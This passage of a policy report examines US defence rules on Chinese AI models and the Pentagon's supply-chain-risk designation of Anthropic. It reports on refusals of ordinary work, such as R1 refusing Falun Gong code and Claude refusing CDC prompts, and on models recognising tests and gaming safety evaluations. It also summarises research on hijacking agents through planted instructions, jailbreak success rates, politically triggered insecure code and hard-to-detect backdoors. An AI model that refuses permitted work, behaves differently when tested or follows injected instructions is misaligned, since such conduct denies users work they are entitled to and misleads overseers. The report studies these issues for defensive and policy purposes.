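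The Secretary of Defense had 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of this AI from the department's systems and devices. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using it "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. The company that sells the army its surveillance drone therefore could not use DeepSeek to write the drone's software, but its marketing staff could still use it for civilian business. The section does not mention subcontractors, so a cautious prime contractor would write the ban into its agreements with the aerial-imagery firm and the packaging company.

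The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for four purposes: scientific research; testing and similar analysis for national security; operations such as counterterrorism; and "mission critical functions". He must then take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk. The last purpose could cover almost any system that a unit would struggle to do without.

For other foreign AI, the duty is much weaker. The Secretary only had to consider, within the same 30 days, issuing guidance to exclude AI that he finds to be a national security risk. The provision covers developers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, developers under the unchecked influence of one of those countries, and developers on certain US government blacklists. If he issues the guidance, it binds contractors too. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026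 National Defense Authorization Act* and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) both miss this difference and describe the section as a ban on AI from all four countries. A contractor who followed them would comply with the law but exclude more AI than it requires.

Other rules partly fill the gap. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* summarises a separate section of the same act, which bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a set of contracting rules, prohibits contracts with companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In July 2026 a court temporarily lifted a related restriction on dealing with firms that share Alibaba's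 lobbyists, but the department told its contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every other purpose. The prohibition does not by itself stop a contractor from downloading Qwen, because it concerns whom the department signs contracts with.

In February 2025, ten months before Congress acted, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices and to block further use. That wording fits apps that users install and websites they visit, although "products" could include downloaded weights. Congress's ban depends on who developed the AI, so it applies wherever the AI runs.

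### Which risks remain on an isolated computer

A ban on DeepSeek addresses three risks. The company could read what users send it, the weights could contain hidden or slanted behaviour, and users could come to depend on a supplier that Beijing can influence. The size of each risk depends on where the model runs.

| Risk | DeepSeek's own service | Weights on the user's isolated computers |
|---|---|---|
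| Data reaches the supplier | Every prompt does | None does, unless a person or another program carries it out |
| Hidden or slanted behaviour | Present, and the supplier can change it at any time | Present, but fixed |
| Dependence on the supplier | The supplier can end the service at once | The copy keeps working, but updates may stop |

DeepSeek's record gives some reason for concern about data. VentureBeat reports that the security firm Wiz found a database the company had left exposed in January 2025, and that another firm found flaws in its iPhone app. Neither problem matters to an army that runs the weights on a sealed network. If the army has checked the weights file and its loading software for ordinary malicious code, the file cannot send a message by itself.

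Isolating a model does not change the behaviour it learned in training. It limits some of the consequences, since a model with no connection cannot send passwords to an outsider. But if the army uses the model to summarise intelligence or write control software, a slanted summary or a flaw in the code can still cause damage inside the sealed network.

Dependence on a family of models builds up slowly, as engineers write prompts, tests and other software around it and later want its next version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing has also considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Either step could leave the army with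 an ageing model and months of work to replace it, although neither would disable a copy the army already has.

### The US government's tests

The government's evidence on Chinese models comes mostly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that helped write DARPA's AI Forge agenda. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which measured ability. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

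The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated workplace and planted malicious instructions in what they read. Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. R1-0528 then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

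Hijacking matters more than jailbreaking to most military users. An army's planners have little reason to bypass their own model's safeguards, but an opponent can put instructions into a document that the model will read. This can also happen on an isolated network, for example when an analyst loads captured files.

CAISI also measured political slant, using 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. An agency that tested this model only in English and then used it on Chinese documents would have missed most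 of the slant.

### Later models and the limits of the tests

In its study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one estimate of ability, using a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts θ to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro had looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, so buyers have good reason to run their own tests.

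V4 Pro was also cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. In 2025 CAISI had found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best model for 35% less.

The security gap has narrowed as well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its developer, Z.ai, was formerly called Zhipu and is on a US trade blacklist. To test for hijacking, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, with four possible goals for the attacker. For each model and each combination of goal and hiding place, it selected the most effective of 31 public attacks. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other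 open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 did less well at refusing dangerous requests. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and never declined to help build software exploits. A joint test with the UK AI Security Institute had a similar result for Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These figures help officials judge what criminals might do with a free model, but they have little bearing on whether the model would harm an army that uses it.

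CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models it was compared with, and ran them on its own servers, so these results apply to a user who does the same. The comparison with the closed American models is uneven, because CAISI tested those with their suppliers' extra safeguards and the Chinese models without any, as each normally reaches users. An army that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 could get better results.

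CAISI also has an interest in the results of its tests. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the first DeepSeek study as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI shows the gap between the US and China widening, while an independent index shows it roughly steady. But CAISI published V4 Pro's low costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, neither of which helps the case for a ban. It also describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat much of the work.

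DARPA warns in AI Forge that models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went within a few months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. V4 Pro's reasoning described one scenario as probably fictional.

None of these results is evidence that anyone meant to harm foreign users. One would expect a developer that spent little on security to produce models that are easy to hijack, and a government would gain little from secretly planting a weakness that any criminal can exploit. The political slant is probably partly deliberate, because Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but DeepSeek would have had to follow those rules even if it had no foreign customers.

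### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) addresses hidden behaviour more directly. The American security company tested whether R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention a subject that is sensitive in China. Its researchers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the opening instructions, one of which told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code, and on a sample of 85 answers it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, measured against a human grader.

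With no trigger words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open-weight model. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more flawed answers in every hundred. Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers, and picking a striking result from 121 versions tends to exaggerate the effect. However, CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several versions, including ones that mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

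The researchers also asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page and see the users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Often it worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, then refused in a single line. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or service, so the refusals and the insecure code would also occur on an isolated computer.

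CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It thinks it more likely that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that these associations led it to write worse code. The effect is small, which fits that explanation. Mentioning Tibet raised the rate of flawed code from about one answer in five to just over one in four, whereas the triggers in TrojAI's test models worked nearly every time. But a saboteur might prefer a weak effect because it is easier to deny, so these rates don't rule out intent. Investigators would need DeepSeek's training data or internal messages to settle the question.

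Either way, a contractor whose engineers often mention Taiwan or the South China Sea in their prompts would have to repeat the experiment with their own tasks and vocabulary. CrowdStrike recommends this sort of testing for any coding assistant. Nobody has shown that later DeepSeek models, or Chinese vision models like the one a drone might use, have the same fault.

### Western products with a Chinese parent

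A contractor can easily avoid DeepSeek's website, but Chinese weights inside other companies' products are much harder to avoid. Cursor, an American coding tool, uses a model that its developer fine-tuned from a Chinese open-weight one, which The Decoder says made it significantly cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. The House Homeland Security Committee examined Cursor's developer along with Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. It found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

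Suppose an American firm fine-tunes DeepSeek's R1 on aircraft manuals and sells the result as a maintenance assistant. Whether section 1532 bans the product depends on how one reads the definition. If the parent model came from a different Chinese company, the section would not ban the product unless the Secretary had issued guidance against that company.

On a narrow reading, the assistant is legal because the ban covers AI or successor AI "developed by" DeepSeek, and the American firm developed the assistant. "Successor" would then mean DeepSeek's own next model. On a broad reading, the ban covers the assistant because fine-tuning may have changed R1's weights only slightly, so a contractor who uses the assistant is still using DeepSeek's AI.

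The broad reading makes more sense for a lightly altered model, since otherwise anyone could avoid the ban with a few hours of training. It becomes less convincing as the changes grow, and Congress did not say how much change would take a model outside the ban. A contractor would be wise to treat any model with DeepSeek weights as covered, or to get written permission before using it.

Distilled models are even harder to exclude by country of origin. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that this model had much the same biases as R1, often in a more extreme form. The ban covers it because DeepSeek developed it. If an American company trained Llama on the same answers, the model might also have R1's faults, but section 1532 would probably not apply because the weights and the developer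 would be American. US security agencies also accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Some of what a "Chinese" model has learned may therefore come from American ones.

Civilian purchasing has the same problem of definition. GSA buys for much of the federal government, and a draft clause in its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Cursor's model could pass or fail that test depending on whether its base model counts.

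The law firm Freshfields points out that, to comply, a contractor has to investigate both where a model came from and who owns its developer. The contractor can start by asking each supplier to name the base model and to promise to give notice before changing it. An AI bill of materials would hold this information if the supplier filled it in honestly. Tests of whether one model derives from another can expose a renamed model, but not a distilled one. If the product is hosted, the contractor may have little to rely on beyond what the supplier says.

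The government may have little more than the contractor's word that a system contains no banned model. Under the Pentagon's existing ban on Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment in critical missions, a bidder declares whether it will supply any. The contracting official can accept a "no" unless he has an independent reason to doubt it. This works tolerably for a radio, which an inspector can find and identify later, but a false declaration about a model may never be discovered.

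### Is origin a good test?

Supporters of exclusion can argue that it is easy to apply. An official can look up a company's name in minutes, while testing a model thoroughly takes months and may still miss a backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, a clean test result offers little reassurance, and refusing the supplier is the only precaution that does not depend on finding the flaw. Refusal also sacrifices little where good alternatives exist. For most office work on a hosted model, the Pentagon loses little by using GPT-5.4 mini instead of V4 Pro.

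Supporters also want to act before dependence sets in. The committee compares Chinese AI with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Another House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying because the equipment was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is fair on dependence but weaker on security. Huawei's equipment stayed connected to networks and needed updates from its maker, whereas an army can run a frozen model without contact with China.

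Critics object that country of origin is a poor guide to how a model behaves. R1-0528 was easy to hijack and GLM-5.2 was not, though both are Chinese. American models are vulnerable too, so approving a model because it is American does not ensure that it is secure. In a public contest that CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

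Supporters of the ban can reply that they never meant it to replace testing. A domestic developer may be careless, but a US court can order it to hand over documents, and it does not answer to a rival government. This is a good reply as long as officials also test the domestic model, which Section 1532 does not require them to do.

Critics also object that a ban can push a buyer away from models it could inspect. Many of the best American models are available only as hosted services, so outsiders cannot scan their weights, freeze a version or run them on a sealed network. Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan; Berkeley Investigates Qwen "Lying"*, reports that researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind used Qwen3 and Kimi K2 to study how to detect when a model conceals what it knows. They needed models that withhold information,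 and these do so on political subjects.

The research waiver covers much of this work, and an army that wants to inspect weights can choose an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. But it may have to accept a weaker model, since the House committee itself found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price buyers want. The limits of the TrojAI detectors also reduce the value of inspection.

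The weight a model's country of origin deserves depends on how the model is used. Chinese origin is a strong reason to keep sensitive data away from DeepSeek's hosted service, and a fair reason not to build a weapon around DeepSeek's models, since the Chinese government could withhold the next version. It is a weak reason to exclude a fixed copy that drafts routine documents on a computer with no network connection. The army would learn more from testing that copy than from knowing where its developer is based. A rule about foreign origin also doesn't help when the Pentagon has a dispute with a domestic supplier, as it did with Anthropic in 2026.

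## Anthropic and the Pentagon: when a domestic supplier is called a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the American company that develops the language model Claude, a supply-chain risk. This formal finding allows the government to exclude a supplier from procurement. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to allow two uses. The Pentagon did not claim to have found malicious code in the model. Two federal courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could treat the company as a security risk.

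### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that three other American AI companies signed similar contracts that month.

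Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

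Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore mostly about who should decide on such uses. The Pentagon can change its own policy on autonomous weapons without asking a supplier.

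The talks then broke down within days:

- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused in a public statement.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company.
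- **3 March:** Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. Anthropic received a notice of each the next day.
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, which meant by 1 September, and extended the ban to contractors' defence work.

The department's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed one of its red lines. Michael later described two episodes behind the memo. He said Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military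 operation in a comment to a software vendor. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### Two laws with different definitions

Both of the statutes Hegseth used refer to a "supply chain risk", but they define it differently.

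| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A wider range of information technology |
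| What the Secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent security interest if he acts before hearing the supplier |
| Where the supplier sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act gives a supplier 60 days to take its case straight to the D.C. Circuit. The two cases therefore ran in parallel.

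On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military AI supplies in wartime, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts.

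### Why the California court set one designation aside

Lin decided the case without a trial because neither side disputed the essential facts. She read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and negotiated over them for months. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms.

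The department had also skipped required steps. In his papers, Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available but did not discuss any. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to press reports in the court record.

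She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost on one main claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other

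The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) dealt only with the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

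Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that "or otherwise manipulate" covers only hostile acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the majority disagreed, finding that the word does not always imply bad intent and that the act concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. In a later filing quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

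Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so by this definition it manipulates how Claude works. Katsas called this a "certainty" rather than just a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that the company acts "with noble intentions".

The majority then found that Hegseth had good grounds for his decision. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges relied on cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users, and on the dispute over the military operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could use training to enforce the limits in its contract and was prepared to do so, which gave the department grounds to worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority also found that Hegseth did not have to examine every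 system that used Claude to see which ones could safely keep it. It accepted that such a review would be slow, expensive and uncertain, and that he could choose a "clean break".

Henderson argued that the majority had read the phrase out of context. If a museum forbids visitors to slash, burn "or otherwise alter" a painting, her approach would limit the last words to other kinds of damage, while the majority's would extend them to a restorer cleaning the varnish. She warned that contractors would have to give up lawful restrictions that the government dislikes or risk being labelled national security threats.

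The majority's reading is broad. The National Law Review analysis points out that it could cover a software company that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. It could also cover any AI developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, as all the leading American ones do. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. But that requirement is a weak limit if a court accepts a clean break without a review of individual systems.

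The two courts also disagreed about the government's motives. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic over the contract term, and noted that the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. Lin emphasised that Anthropic's restrictions had also existed for years without anyone calling them a risk. Michael's memo supports both readings. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company turned to the press.

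The contract dispute could explain why the department removed Claude from its own systems, but it is a poor explanation for Hegseth's order that contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no basis in statute. Only the California court had to rule on that order, which may partly explain why Lin took a harsher view.

### The request for a rehearing

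On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their ruling or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It challenges the court's reading of "manipulate", the lack of advance notice and the finding on retaliation, and argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process precedents. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic says in its petition that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

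Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition for rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

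Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The full court had not decided when Morse wrote, and the designation stays in force unless a court or the Pentagon lifts it.

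### What a supplier can change after delivery

Michael's fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation makes sense for some models but not others, depending on who runs the computers.

| Can the supplier… | Hosted by the supplier | Hosted by the government or its contractor | Open-weight, on the user's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| change the weights in use? | Yes, at any time | No, it can only offer a new version | No |
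| switch the model off? | Yes | No, unless it has kept remote access | No |
| read the prompts? | Usually, unless the contract or the design prevents it | No, unless the customer shares them | No |
| build in refusals before delivery? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the user can try to train them out |
| withhold the next version? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Claude Gov belongs in the middle column. Anthropic gave evidence in California that once it has delivered the model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

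Michael had also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed model with frozen weights cannot degrade this way. It can become less suitable when its surroundings change, as the hypothetical drone's model did in the desert, but the supplier does not cause that.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly poison the next version.

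This is a more serious concern. The BadNets and TrojAI research showed that both ordinary tests and specialised detectors can miss a backdoor. The government cited no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss one in Claude, although this research gives some reason to think they might. However, any developer could poison a model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason for treating Claude differently was its distrust of Anthropic.

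The D.C. Circuit relied on refusals that Anthropic openly trains into its models. These refusals stay in the weights after delivery, and Anthropic can neither remove them nor add new ones remotely. In the best-documented example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. According to the California court, the two disputed restrictions on the Pentagon's systems existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit's majority was more concerned with what the company could train into a model.

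Unexpected refusals would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a missile-defence system uses a language model to choose which interceptor to fire, and the model refuses because the request resembles autonomous killing. The crew may have only seconds to react. The Pentagon could test for such refusals before deployment, but a model may answer a request in one wording and refuse it in another. Even 300 requests without a refusal would show only that the true refusal rate is probably below about 1%, which is not good enough for a system that must work nearly every time.

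With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could itself try to train out the refusals, but it would then have to retest the altered model for everything else. It would also have to find an open-weight model good enough for the work.

A government can also cut users off from a model. Harris and Cho note that the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them 18 days later. An allied army that relied on Anthropic to host either model could have lost access through no decision of its own or the company's.

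### The best arguments on each side

The Pentagon's best argument holds even if the supplier would never sabotage its model. A commander needs to know beforehand whether a system will work, and a refusal on principle does as much damage as a fault. Having to call a company for permission would be unworkable in combat. If an operation is lawful, a government that answers to voters should decide whether to carry it out, and no supplier should have a veto.

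Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes on critical work but reserves control over lawful uses, because the military cannot then be sure what it has bought.

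Anthropic's supporters can answer that its openness removed much of this uncertainty. Unlike a saboteur, Anthropic put its limits in writing, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. One of the limits was also a warning about quality, and a sensible buyer wants to know when a part is unfit for a certain use. A government that punishes such warnings gives suppliers a reason to drop their safeguards or keep quiet about weaknesses, which soldiers may then discover in combat. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

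The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to build a weapon around Claude on Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier. But the argument is a weak reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude to draft a maintenance manual, because neither of Anthropic's restrictions would apply to that work. The Pentagon replied that ordinary procurement rules would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. However, Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

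There is little direct evidence yet that the designation has made other developers weaken their safeguards. The danger is plausible, though, because a developer can avoid the same designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

### How hard it was to remove Claude

There appears to be no public account of what the removal cost the Pentagon or whether it met its deadline of 1 September. The majority accepted that a system-by-system review would be slow and expensive, which suggests that Claude had many uses at the Pentagon.

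Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. Removing a chatbot this quickly is relatively easy when employees use it alongside other tools. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to work out which activities depended on Claude and find alternatives.

Contractors had more trouble because many had built Claude into their own products. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced cancelled contracts and disrupted work, and had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These accounts come from companies that opposed the ban, and none includes a total cost.

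To replace a language model, engineers have to find every program that uses it, including products from other companies. They then have to rewrite prompts that suited the old model, repeat the tests and get security approval for the new version.

If a department has 60 such programs and each takes one team three weeks, the work would take one team 180 weeks. Finishing within 180 days would require seven teams. They would also need good records of where the old model is used, which an AI bill of materials could provide.

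### What contractors had to certify

The ban applies to companies through their contracts, mainly through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids a contractor to supply or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". After the September ruling, the National Law Review analysis reported that contractors across the defence industry had been asked to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. The wording of these requests varied. A later National Law Review article advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses of Claude, and to check exactly what a certificate covers before signing it. Some contractors may also have to report or remove products.

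The scope of the clause is unclear. For example, it might cover a contractor's use of Claude in the accounting program that handles its defence invoices, or in an office tool that all its employees share. The trade associations complained of having no clear guidance on work that Claude had helped to produce.

Suppose the aerial-imagery firm in the drone's supply chain used Claude last year to write the program that sorts its training pictures, and the program runs without Claude. The firm could honestly certify that it no longer uses Claude, but not that Claude contributed nothing to the drone. The prime contractor would have to take the firm's word for either statement. Some contractors may decide it is simpler to drop Anthropic's products altogether, which would extend the ban's effect well beyond its legal scope.

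### Several suppliers instead of one

By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including Google and xAI, on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic was not among them. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them would hold a veto over it.

Using several suppliers gives the Pentagon more bargaining power and a fallback if one of them withdraws. But an "any lawful use" clause governs only what the department may do with a model, and the model may still refuse a task because of its training. Using several suppliers also gives little protection against weaknesses that their models share, such as the vulnerability to hijacking that CAISI found in all 13 models it studied.

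An untested fallback is also of little use. If an army plans its supply convoys with one company's model and keeps another in reserve, it should regularly run the same planning tasks on both, including the tasks a model is most likely to refuse. It would then know how much performance it would lose by switching, and how long the switch would take, before a dispute or a court ruling forced it to switch.

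## Aviation and industrial control: what regulators ask before a learned component may affect safety

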